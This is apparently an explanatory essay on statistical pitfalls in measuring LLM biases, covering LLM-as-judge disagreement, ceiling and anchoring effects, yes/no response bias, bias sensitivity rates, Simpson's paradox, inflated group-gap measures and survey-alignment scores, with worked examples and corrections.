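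Across 800 conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, which researchers usually accept as good agreement. But their scores led to different conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons with the control conversations, and in 7 of those the effects had opposite signs.

The reason is that GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0. Its average score for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with 0.289 from Claude Sonnet 4. If a chatbot responded to escalation by setting a boundary in 60% of its replies and mildly encouraging the user in the other 40%, both judges would score it 0.8 on average. That is about 0.5 above Claude Sonnet 4's control average and 0.4 below GPT-5.2's, so escalation would seem to make the chatbot worse according to Claude Sonnet 4 and better according to GPT-5.2. The rubric may cause this disagreement, because a reply to a homework question has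 no boundary to maintain and a judge could reasonably score it either 0 or 1.

A rank correlation can't reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on where on the scale each judge starts. Most of the 0.80 correlation also came from large differences between chatbots. Within a single chatbot the correlation averaged only 0.47, and it was lowest for chatbots whose scores were bunched together. Both judges still put the eight chatbots in the same order. Singh and colleagues treat that order as their reliable finding and the effect sizes as specific to each judge.

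### Anchored judges: a result that passed the check

Whenever high scores fall, a ceiling effect is a possible explanation, and researchers can test for it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. This note lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points across the eight models. The reduction was reliable for seven of them and ranged from 0.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.71 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet.

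The researchers had chosen texts that would typically score between 3 and 5, close to the top of the scale. If the note merely made the judges more erratic, scores near 5 would have fallen on average because they had little room to rise. Scores did fall further for texts nearer the top, by an extra 0.21 points for each point closer, although this estimate became imprecise after adjustment for the model and the type of task.

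A more direct test used the 60 combinations of model and text with an average score between 3.0 and 4.5 before the note. Scores fell in 50 of the 60, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points, almost the full effect. The note would have to add random error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points to lower a score of 4.0 by 0.23 through clipping alone. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, but their standard deviation was only about 0.6, even with the differences between texts included.

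Two other results count against the ceiling explanation. On one creative-writing text that GPT-4.1 had always scored 5, the note cut the probability of the digit 5 from 93% to zero and raised that of 4 from 7% to 100%. More erratic judgement would have spread the probability over several digits. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 assign categories instead of ratings to 219 messages that an earlier system had classified correctly. Adding a wrong "previous" label to the prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to 68%.

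The shift is therefore real, but it is not necessarily irrational. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not tell the judges that the previous scores were random, and a low score from a competent earlier judge is some evidence that a text is poor. A rational judge would react more strongly to a previous score of 1.0 than to one of 3.9. On the creative-writing text, however, the value of the previous score made almost no difference to the probabilities of the digits. On a summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the previous score, which is consistent with rational updating.

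### Reversing the scale

A judge may also give many 5s because it favours high numbers, whatever they mean in the rubric. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst quality. They converted each reversed score s back to 6 − s and counted how often the result matched the original score. A judge that follows the rubric should give matching scores, apart from random variation.

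To allow for that variation, the researchers ran the original rubric twice and used the agreement between the two runs as a noise null. They call this agreement the "floor", although it has nothing to do with the bottom of the rating scale. The correction changed the ranking of the judges. On a benchmark of summaries, two models looked almost equally robust until the researchers took repeat agreement into account:

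| Judge | Agreement after reversal | Agreement on repeating the original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.8% | 97.7% | 16.9 points |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.9% | 86.2% | 4.2 points |

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the rubric lowered agreement below the repeat rate in 34 of 35 comparisons, and by more than 2 points in 30. The choice of noise null matters a little, because a reversed rubric may produce less stable scores. For gpt-4o-mini on a subset of the summaries, two reversed runs agreed 86.6% of the time and two original runs 90.2%. Using the average of these rates as the null, instead of the original rate, reduced the difference from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

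As a remedy, Kim and colleagues average the scores from both directions. On the two benchmarks with graded human ratings, this brought the scores closer to the human ones than a single run did in 13 of 14 cases, though part of that gain could come from averaging any two runs. Averaging can offset a preference for high numbers, but it can't remove the effect of a ceiling, because an excellent answer is at the end of the scale in both directions and random errors lower its score each time.

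### What the remedies assume

Ordinal models drop the assumption that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the scores of several LLM judges, uses the formula

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − βₖ)))

where θ is the quality of the answer, α measures how sharply the judge responds to quality, and βₖ is the threshold for a score of at least k. Each judge has its own α and thresholds, so a judge that rarely gives 0 simply has a very low first threshold. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a related model with separate terms for the difficulty of the item and the severity of the judge. It warns that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced can reverse the estimated effects, and that collecting more data doesn't correct the error.

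These models assume that all judges rate the same underlying quality and that each judge's thresholds stay fixed across conditions. The second assumption could fail in the chatbot study if GPT-5.2 avoided 0 mainly when there was no boundary to maintain. The models also require variation in the scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a judge that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a 5-point scale, so a researcher can estimate only two of its four thresholds. If every score is the same, as in Claude's fairness ratings of Person X, a researcher can't tell from the data how far beyond the end point the answers would have gone.

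A Tobit model treats each recorded score as an unlimited score clipped to the scale, and estimates the missing part from the share of clipped scores. In the essay example with a standard deviation of 0.5, 34% of group B's scores would be at the ceiling before the edit and 95% after it. Under a normal distribution, that change is a shift of two standard deviations, which is the full 1 point. The calculation assumes normal errors with the same spread everywhere, which is doubtful for a judge that gives only whole numbers. The model also makes little sense for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

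In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this approach on people's ratings in a study of whether writing an AI-assisted story about a policy risk changes attitudes to it. Their second experiment measured attitudes with sliders from 0 to 100 to reduce ceiling effects, but a Tobit model still gave larger effects than ordinary regression.

Researchers can also design the test to keep ratings away from the ends of the scale. They can use items that score near the middle, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did in their check, but this assumes that a judge treats mediocre and excellent answers alike. They can also use a wider scale. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of gains and losses, on a scale from −50 to +50, flatten out for large amounts. The paper names the limited scale as a possible cause and proposes a test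 with a wider or unlimited one, which the researchers have not run. It also argues that a symmetric scale would not make gains look different from losses, but this holds only if the ratings of gains and losses come equally close to their ends of the scale.

Asking a judge to choose between two answers removes the ceiling and can reveal biases that don't show up in ratings. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, found one judge whose scores did not change when the researchers made a recording louder. In direct comparisons, the same judge preferred the louder version 59% of the time. But as with the hiring questions, a forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference.

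A researcher can use a simulation to estimate how much of a result the ceiling would produce by itself. The researcher assumes an unbiased judge that rewards every improvement equally, adds random error, clips the scores to the scale and runs the planned analysis on many simulated datasets. For the essays, this gives a difference-in-differences of about −0.7, so a real result of −0.9 would suggest a bias of about −0.2. The researcher can then add a bias of known size to check that the analysis recovers it. The estimate depends on a guess about what lies beyond the end of the scale. If group B's essays started at 4.5 instead of 4.8, the ceiling alone would produce −0.5.

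## Uneven base rates and one-sided error counts

An unbiased agent answering yes/no questions can say "no" far more often than "no" is correct when "no" has the higher base rate and the evidence is weak. Forced choices and error counts can distort results in similar ways.

### When "no" is the better bet

Let p be the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", and suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An agent that wants to be right as often as possible should say "yes" only if the likelihood ratio is high enough:

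P(evidence | yes) / P(evidence | no) > (1 − p)/p

If 20% of the true answers are "yes", the evidence has to favour "yes" by more than 4 to 1.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made from noisy evidence, shows how often that happens. In its simplest version the agent sees a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution is centred on 0 when the true answer is "no" and on d′ when it is "yes", so d′ measures how well the agent can tell the two apart. The rule becomes

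say "yes" if x > d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

With d′ = 1 and p = 0.2, the threshold is 1.89. The agent says "yes" to 19% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and to 3% of the others, or about 6% of all questions. Its accuracy is 81%. If it had to say "yes" 20% of the time, to match the true rate, its accuracy would fall to 78%, which is worse than always saying "no".

| d′ | Says "yes" | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Gap |
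|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1% | 99.9% | 99 points |
| 1 | 6% | 19% | 97% | 78 points |
| 2 | 16% | 62% | 95% | 33 points |
| 3 | 19% | 85% | 98% | 12 points |

The gap is largest when the agent knows least. Balancing the test set does not remove the gap, because it depends on the agent's prior and not on the share of "yes" questions.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in four models. They sorted questions by whether the model's knowledge of the answer was correct, wrong or missing. The lean toward "no" was strongest when the knowledge was missing, as it would be for a rational agent with a prior below 50%.

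However, they also asked each question as a choice between a statement and its negation, and their score is half the difference between the accuracy gaps in the two formats. A prior about the facts should affect both formats equally and cancel. On the questions that the models could not answer, the score was still positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, so part of the lean comes from the yes/no format. When Song and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B reply "Unanswerable" to such questions, it withdrew 94% of its "no" answers but only 30% to 46% of its "yes" answers, so its "no" had apparently meant "I don't know".

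### Swapping what "yes" means

A more general test is to ask each question twice, so that "yes" means opposite things. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" endorses it. Then

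stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

response bias = p₊ − p₋

The same formulas work for factual claims. The agent with d′ = 1 accepts the claim 6% of the time in both wordings, so its stance is −0.88 and its response bias is 0. A model that has no view but says "no" 94% of the time accepts the claim 6% of the time in one wording and 94% in the other, so its stance is 0 and its response bias is −0.88. A researcher who used only the first wording would get 6% "yes" from both and could not tell them apart. Reversing the wording separates them because a learned prior is about the claim, so the agent's usual answer changes from "no" to "yes", while a model with a response bias keeps saying "no".

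Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used this idea to test whether language models show acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. He asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts, wording each question in several ways. A neutral wording offered two labels, such as "Non-Compete" and "Other". Other wordings asked whether the first label applied, whether the model agreed that it applied, or whether the model disagreed. Braun concluded that the models lean toward "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

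The evidence for that conclusion depends on a doubtful baseline. Switching from the neutral wording to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second label by 31% to 203%. But with the neutral wording, the models chose the first label 52% to 88% of the time, although it was correct for only 49% of the questions. Compared with the correct answers, three models said "no" too often in the yes/no wording and two said it too rarely.

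The baseline is even less suitable for the "disagree" wording, where "no" means that the first label applies. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the *second* label in the neutral wording. In that wording, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first label 2,915 times and the second 479 times. With perfect consistency, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,915 times, six times the baseline. It answered "no" 1,390 times, which Braun counts as a 190% rise in "no".

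Combining the "agree" and "disagree" wordings avoids the baseline problem, because a consistent agent says "no" to exactly one question in each pair. In Braun's table, GPT-4o said "no" 51% of the time, while the other four models said it 35% to 40% of the time, which is a lean toward "yes". The paper's text implies that the table's "disagree" counts are reversed, which would make the range 39% to 77%. The table is more plausible as printed. On clauses about soliciting customers, GPT-4o answered 77 of 84 "agree" questions correctly, and reversing the counts would mean it got 80 of 84 "disagree" questions wrong. Under either reading, at least one of the five models does not lean toward "no".

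Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) provide better evidence for response bias in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They told 29 models, for example, that Savir must be at the party, and asked "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" Changing "true" to "false" reverses the correct answer. Their bias score is the accuracy when "yes" is correct minus the accuracy when "no" is correct, averaged so that valid and invalid inferences count equally. An agent that merely expected most inferences to be valid would score 0, and a model that always says "yes" would score +1. Qwen3-0.6B scored +0.84, and the smallest Gemma 4 model scored −0.66. So response biases exist, but their direction differs between models.

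The reversed question has to be unambiguous, because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when Hasan and colleagues wrote the negation as "incorrect" or "invalid", and 18% when they wrote "not correct" or "not valid". In an earlier test of acquiescence, *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues used the similarly ambiguous "Wouldn't you agree...?" and found no consistent human-like pattern across nine older models. Misspellings, which don't affect people's answers, also shifted the models' answers significantly, so a change after rewording was weak evidence of acquiescence in any case.

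A response bias near zero is not proof that the wording has no effect. Huang models the two answers as

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's stance measured separately on rating scales, m is the pull of the wording and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. If m and s are both 0.1, the response bias is 0.46 when the model is undecided (θ = 0) but only 0.02 when θ = 0.5. A test made up of easy questions would therefore miss it.

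Opposing biases can also cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a response bias of −0.91, of which Huang attributes −0.70 to the word "no" and −0.21 to the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna's response bias was only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and balanced the labels and their order, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A bias toward affirming, offset by a bias against the word "yes", would produce this result.

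The swap shows that a lean follows the word, but it can't show where the lean came from. If the answer to most yes/no questions in a model's training text was "no", saying "no" when in doubt would have been a good policy there, but it is still an error on a test where both answers are equally common.

### From a 51% belief to 100% of the answers

An agent that always names the most likely option will name it 100% of the time even if it believes that option is only 51% likely, as in the earlier hiring example. This affects how to read *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025), which compares what models say about social groups with how they act when playing members of those groups.

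Each direct question gave a situation and a person's decision, and the model had to pick the group the person most likely belonged to, with "Unknown" as one of the options. In one scenario, officials advise people not to join a protest. When asked about the person's politics, GPT-4o answered "Politically liberal" in all 500 runs.

If GPT-4o drew its answers at random in proportion to its beliefs, 500 identical answers would mean near certainty. Even with a 99% belief, the chance of such a run would be less than 1%. But if it always names the most likely of the five political labels, it might put "liberal" at only 24% and each of the others at 19%. Repeating the question cannot distinguish these possibilities, because an agent that always names the most likely label gives the same answer every time. GPT-4o did not choose "unknown", which suggests that its beliefs about the groups differed,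 but does not show by how much.

Li and colleagues measure bias with the demographic parity difference:

parity difference = highest rate in any group − lowest rate in any group

The direct-question scores exclude "unknown" answers. GPT-4o's average over 12 combinations of scenario and social category was 0.083, with a standard deviation of 0.276, which is what one score of 1 and eleven scores of 0 would give. A score that jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the model names a group is a poor measure of how strong its beliefs are.

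In the simulations, GPT-4o wrote 100 personas for each group and then made a decision as each persona. The average parity difference was 0.549. In the protest scenario, 99 of 100 Asian personas followed the official advice, and none of the Black or Native American personas did.

Much smaller differences in the model's estimates could also produce large gaps. Suppose the model assigns members of one group an average 49% chance of joining the protest and members of another 51%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point among the personas in each group. If each persona takes the more likely action, 16% of the first group and 84% of the second will join, and the parity difference will be 0.68. If the averages were 55% and 95%, nearly everyone in both groups would join and the parity difference would be close to 0. Under this response rule, the score depends mainly on whether the group averages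 fall on opposite sides of 50%.

The same rule can explain a contradiction that Li and colleagues report. When a flood threatened, 73% of the personas defined by gender evacuated, but only 39% of those defined by politics. Everyone has both a gender and a political outlook, so the two rates should match if both sets of personas represent the same population. Suppose the model's estimated evacuation rates are 65% for women and 55% for men, and 75% for liberals and 45% for conservatives. With groups of equal size, both pairs average 60%, so the estimates are consistent. If every persona takes the likelier action for its group, all the men and women evacuate, but only the liberals do among the political personas, which is half of them.

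These results are better evidence of the direction of the model's beliefs than of their strength. Li and colleagues found six predictions they could test in research on human behaviour, and GPT-4o's differences matched the direction of all six. They call the differences "markedly amplified" compared with real life, but acknowledge that they could not compare the sizes directly. Asking the model how many of 100 such people would join the protest, or reading its token probabilities, would measure strength better. For anyone using the personas to simulate a population, however, a group in which nobody follows official advice is a serious error whatever the model believes. Whether it would be fair to use accurate group base rates is a separate question.

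A related problem occurs in image generation. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the gender ratios for various occupations in Stable Diffusion's images with those in its training data. The model seemed to exaggerate the imbalances considerably, but the training captions often stated a person's gender and the researchers' prompts did not. When they accounted for such differences, most of the apparent amplification disappeared. The base rate for all pictures of an occupation was the wrong comparison for prompts that left gender out.

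### Counting only the changes for the worse

Suppose an LLM judge answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 900 right. A researcher then edits the prompts in a way that favours neither option but flips a random 10% of the answers. On average, 90 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, because nine times as many answers were right to begin with. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, even though the flips are random.

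Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 biases with edits meant to favour the worse of two answers. For example, they rewrote the worse answer to sound more confident and the better one to sound less so. Their Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR) is

BSR = (answers right before the edit and wrong after it) / (answers right before the edit)

In the example, noise alone produces a score of 90/900, or 10%. Like the absolute shift in Kraishan's study, this score can't go below zero, so random changes never cancel out.

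The simplest correction is to subtract the rate at which wrong answers become right:

corrected rate = (right to wrong)/(initially right) − (wrong to right)/(initially wrong)

In the example, the corrected rate is 90/900 − 10/100 = 0. The correction assumes that every answer is equally likely to flip, which is clearly false for some of the judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 of its 3,777 right answers (10%) but corrected 291 of its 727 wrong ones (40%), so its corrected rate would be −30 points. This is probably because wrong answers are concentrated on close questions, where any change can flip the answer.

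Zhou and colleagues report both counts and compare them with McNemar's test, which checks whether two opposite kinds of change are equally common. The test is appropriate if the judge's answers are equally noisy before and after the edit, because the two counts should then be equal on average, whatever the judge's accuracy. If the edit itself makes the answers noisier, random flips can produce a significant result, as they would for the 90-to-10 split in the example (p < 0.001).

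If all the changes come from noise that was present before the edit, the ratio of right-to-wrong to wrong-to-right changes should be about 1. If the edit causes all the noise and flips each answer with equal probability, the ratio should equal the number of initially right answers divided by the number of initially wrong ones. A mixture of the two kinds of noise gives a ratio in between.

| Judge | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Ratio | Range expected from noise |
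|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 9.2 | 1 to 2.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | 38.5% | 1,149 | 201 | 5.7 | 1 to 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 2.0 | 1 to 5.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 1.3 | 1 to 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 1.3 | 1 to 5.2 |

Five of the 18 judges are clearly above their range: GPT-3.5-Turbo and the four models fine-tuned to write judgements. Noise of this kind can't explain their results. The other 13 may also be biased, but their total counts don't show that they are.

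There is further evidence for seven of those 13, which are reward models that give each answer a numerical score. In all seven, the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank after the edits, in one case from 8.23 to 5.76. Random errors in the scores would leave the average gap unchanged. But the edits may have made the better answers worse, since one edit removes specific details. Zhou and colleagues used another model to check that the better answer was still better after rewriting, but that check does not show that it was still better by as much.

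A placebo edit that rewrites both answers just as heavily would deal with both problems:

corrected BSR = BSR after the bias edit − BSR after the placebo edit

Both rates come from the same initially correct answers, so researchers don't have to assume that all answers are equally stable. The same correction works for counts of right answers that a model abandons under user pressure. Researchers should still report the wrong-to-right changes, because the BSR would not detect the bias of a judge that marks answers down for sounding confident.

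## Pooling unlike questions, groups and runs

Suppose an agent screens applications for two jobs. It ignores applicants' group and shortlists 80% of applicants for the first job and 20% for the second. In group A, 80% of people apply for the first job and the rest apply for the second, while in group B only 20% apply for the first. The agent therefore shortlists 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of group A and 32% of group B. The pooled rates differ by 36 percentage points, although the agent shortlists both groups at the same rate for each job.

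### Different mixes of cases

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a population disappears or reverses in every part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) shows that it cannot happen if the groups have the same mix of cases. Auditors who write the applications can prevent it by sending each job equal numbers from each group, but those who use real applications, or who pool vacancies with different callback rates, have to correct for the mix afterwards.

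Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, describe the best-known real case. The University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes. In the six largest departments the gap was wider, 45% to 30%. But department A admitted 62% of its 825 male applicants and 82% of its 108 female applicants, while department F, to which 341 women applied, admitted 6% of men and 7% of women. Women had mostly applied to departments that rejected most people. Weighted by the same mix of departments for both sexes, the admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women.

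The pooled gap still matters when the mix is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a language model also advises people where to apply, and it steers most of group B toward the second job. A comparison within each job would show no gap, and the 36-point pooled gap would be the right measure of the model's effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Berkeley. If gender influences which department people choose, then correcting for department removes part of gender's effect on admission. The correction is right only if the question is whether departments treated similar applicants differently, and the data can't determine whether that is the question to ask.

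Differences in accuracy have the same problem. An agent that knows the exact odds of every case and names the likelier outcome will be right 90% of the time when the odds are 90 to 10 and 60% of the time when they are 60 to 40. If group A has 80% easier cases and 20% harder ones, and group B has the reverse, the agent will be right 84% of the time for A and 66% for B. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor generally performs unequally on groups whose data differ. They suggest comparing each group with the whole population, reweighted to have that group's mix of cases.

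They also warn that a bad model can pass this check. If the agent guessed on the harder cases, its accuracy would fall to 58% for both group B and the reweighted population. The check shows only whether the model treats similar cases alike, not whether it serves group B well.

Pooling can also hide a bias. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. It found no such effect on average across all contexts, but in ambiguous contexts, fairness became significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but if the model answers the same questions before and after training, the mix of contexts stays the same and the paradox can't occur. More likely, averaging in the other contexts diluted the harm or cancelled it out.

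Averaging over LLM judges carries the same risk. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), two judges labelled the same set of answers to medical prompts. Changing the prompt's writing style raised the share of answers that recommended a visit according to one judge's labels and lowered it according to the other's. Both effects were statistically significant, but their average could easily be zero.

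### Gaps that cannot be negative

Researchers who compare many groups often report the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Like Kraishan's absolute shift, this gap is above zero even when all the differences are due to chance. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about each of eight groups, and its true approval rate is 50% for every group. The standard error of each group's rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.07 percentage points. The range of eight independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.85 standard deviations, so the expected gap is about 20 points. The gap would exceed 30 points in about one study in 20.

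| Number of groups | Expected gap, 50 answers per group | Expected gap, 500 answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 15 points | 4.6 points |
| 8 | 20 points | 6.4 points |
| 40 | 31 points | 9.7 points |

An unbiased model would therefore seem more biased about 40 nationalities than about two genders. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated six common summaries of group differences, and all six were too high on average. Calibration error, a common measure of overconfidence, is also an unsigned summary. For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues give an exact formula:

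expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example with eight groups, the true variance is 0 and the expected observed variance is 0.0707², or 0.005. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the excess.

Confidence intervals need a second correction. They often come from the bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the data, and this resampling adds the sampling noise a second time. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, the 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the first correction. With both corrections, they contained it at least 99% of the time. Lum and colleagues also tested a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. It seemed to miss high earners more often in some racial and age groups than in others, but after both corrections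 the intervals included zero.

For other summaries, a researcher can find the right comparison value by simulation:

1. Estimate a single approval rate from all the groups together.
2. Draw random answers for each group at that rate, using the real group sizes.
3. Compute the gap between the highest and lowest groups.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

The researcher compares the real gap with the average simulated gap, and the p-value is the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the real one. Alternatively, the researcher can build a permutation null by shuffling the group labels on the real answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this 10,000 times to test absolute differences between survey formats. If each question appears once for every group, the researcher should shuffle the labels within each question, so that every group keeps the same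 mix of questions.

Answers from repeated runs of the same question are not independent. Suppose the 50 answers for each group come from five questions, each asked ten times, with different questions for each group, and the model gives the same answer to a question every time. Each group then has five independent answers, and the expected gap is 61 points instead of 20. In this case, a researcher should shuffle whole questions, keeping each question's runs together.

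### Which population does a model resemble?

Another kind of summary measures how closely a model's survey answers match those of different groups of people. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed that such scores can reflect the people more than the model. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

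All the models were substantially biased in how often they chose the letter A. To remove such effects, the researchers asked each question with the answers in many orders and averaged the results. The base models, which had no training to follow instructions, then gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more but were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

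A model that answers 50–50 to everything is 10 points away from a group that splits 60 to 40, and 40 points away from one that splits 90 to 10. It seems to represent the first group better, even though its answers contain no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across the US states, and again in opinion surveys covering about 60 American demographic groups and 60 countries. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier reported that base models best matched moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic groups, which were the groups whose answers were closest to uniform.

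Some of the uniformity came from the averaging. If a model always picks A, its average over all orders of the options is exactly uniform, so a uniform average is not evidence that a model has balanced opinions.

### Newer models and better comparisons

The study's newest models were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so its results are now mainly history. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, with a score that makes the uniform distribution the zero point:

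S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q)/TVD(P, U))

Here P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is the uniform distribution. TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes/no question is the difference between the two shares of "yes". In practice, the researchers average the denominator over each dataset. Ten models scored below zero, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.8, so the best models do carry information about human opinion. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, which worked much better than reading token probabilities, so the older method may have understated how much information models carry.

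The link between similarity and disagreement has also changed. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them where people are most divided. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) likewise found that GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to match more groups as human disagreement increased. A model that puts all its probability on the majority answer would produce this pattern:

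| Artificial model | Distance from a 60–40 group | Distance from a 90–10 group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 50–50 to everything | 10 points | 40 points |
| Always gives the group's majority answer | 40 points | 10 points |

A study that ranks groups by similarity should therefore score both artificial models as well as the real one.

Hu and colleagues also report that five leading models did worse when asked to predict the responses of a specific group instead of the whole population. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and by 1.2 for groups defined by gender. A model that ignored the group could show the same pattern. Suppose half the population is religious, and 80% of religious people and 20% of non-religious people say "yes". A prediction of 50% is exactly right for the population but 30 points off for each group. If 52% of men and 48% of women say "yes", the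 same prediction is only 2 points off for each group.

Comparing an individual with an average creates a different problem. Khan and colleagues prompted five models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. But a country's answer is an average over many people, and a real citizen's answers would also be far from it. If individuals typically differ from their country's average by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two countries' averages differ by 0.15, a citizen's ratio would be about 2. The ratio of 1.94 is therefore weak evidence of failure, though 6.14 is much too high to explain this way.

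Survey format also affects how models answer. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of text, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In *QSTN* (2025), which collected 10.8 million answers from ten models, most models matched human groups better when shown several questions together than one at a time.

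Matching each question separately is also a low bar. A model could predict the support for two policies correctly and miss that supporters of one usually oppose the other. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared the correlations between answers to the World Values Survey with those produced by a small model, Phi-3-mini. They steered it toward ten demographic groups in two ways, with prompts and with fine-tuning on posts from each group. Fine-tuning matched the separate questions better, but prompting matched the correlations better:

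| Source of answers | Similarity to the human correlations |
|---|---|
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.090 |
| Prompted model | 0.158 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 |

The shuffled data are a permutation null, and the split sample shows the best score a model could reach. Both models score above the null but far below that maximum. However, these correlations come from the average answers of ten overlapping groups, such as men, Germans and liberals. Two opinions can correlate across groups without correlating across individuals.

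*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) instead trains a model to produce all of one person's answers, with the questions in random order. The paper proves that the model's error for a group is at most its average error for the individuals in it. But errors about individuals can cancel, so a model can match a group while getting every member wrong.

An agent with consistent beliefs would also give the same answer about a group as it would get by combining its answers about the subgroups. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), the opinions on abortion that GPT-4 and Llama models gave for "women" differed from their combined answers for women of each race, education level and religion.

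### What splitting the data cannot do

Reporting every group separately avoids misleading pooled results, but small groups give noisy estimates. Estimating the gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 answers from each when the rates are near 50%. In the income dataset that Lum and colleagues used, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. Hu and colleagues left out combined groups for this reason. Dropping small groups makes the results more stable, but it often excludes the people a fairness test is meant to protect. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) gives a way to compute confidence intervals for gaps in small samples.

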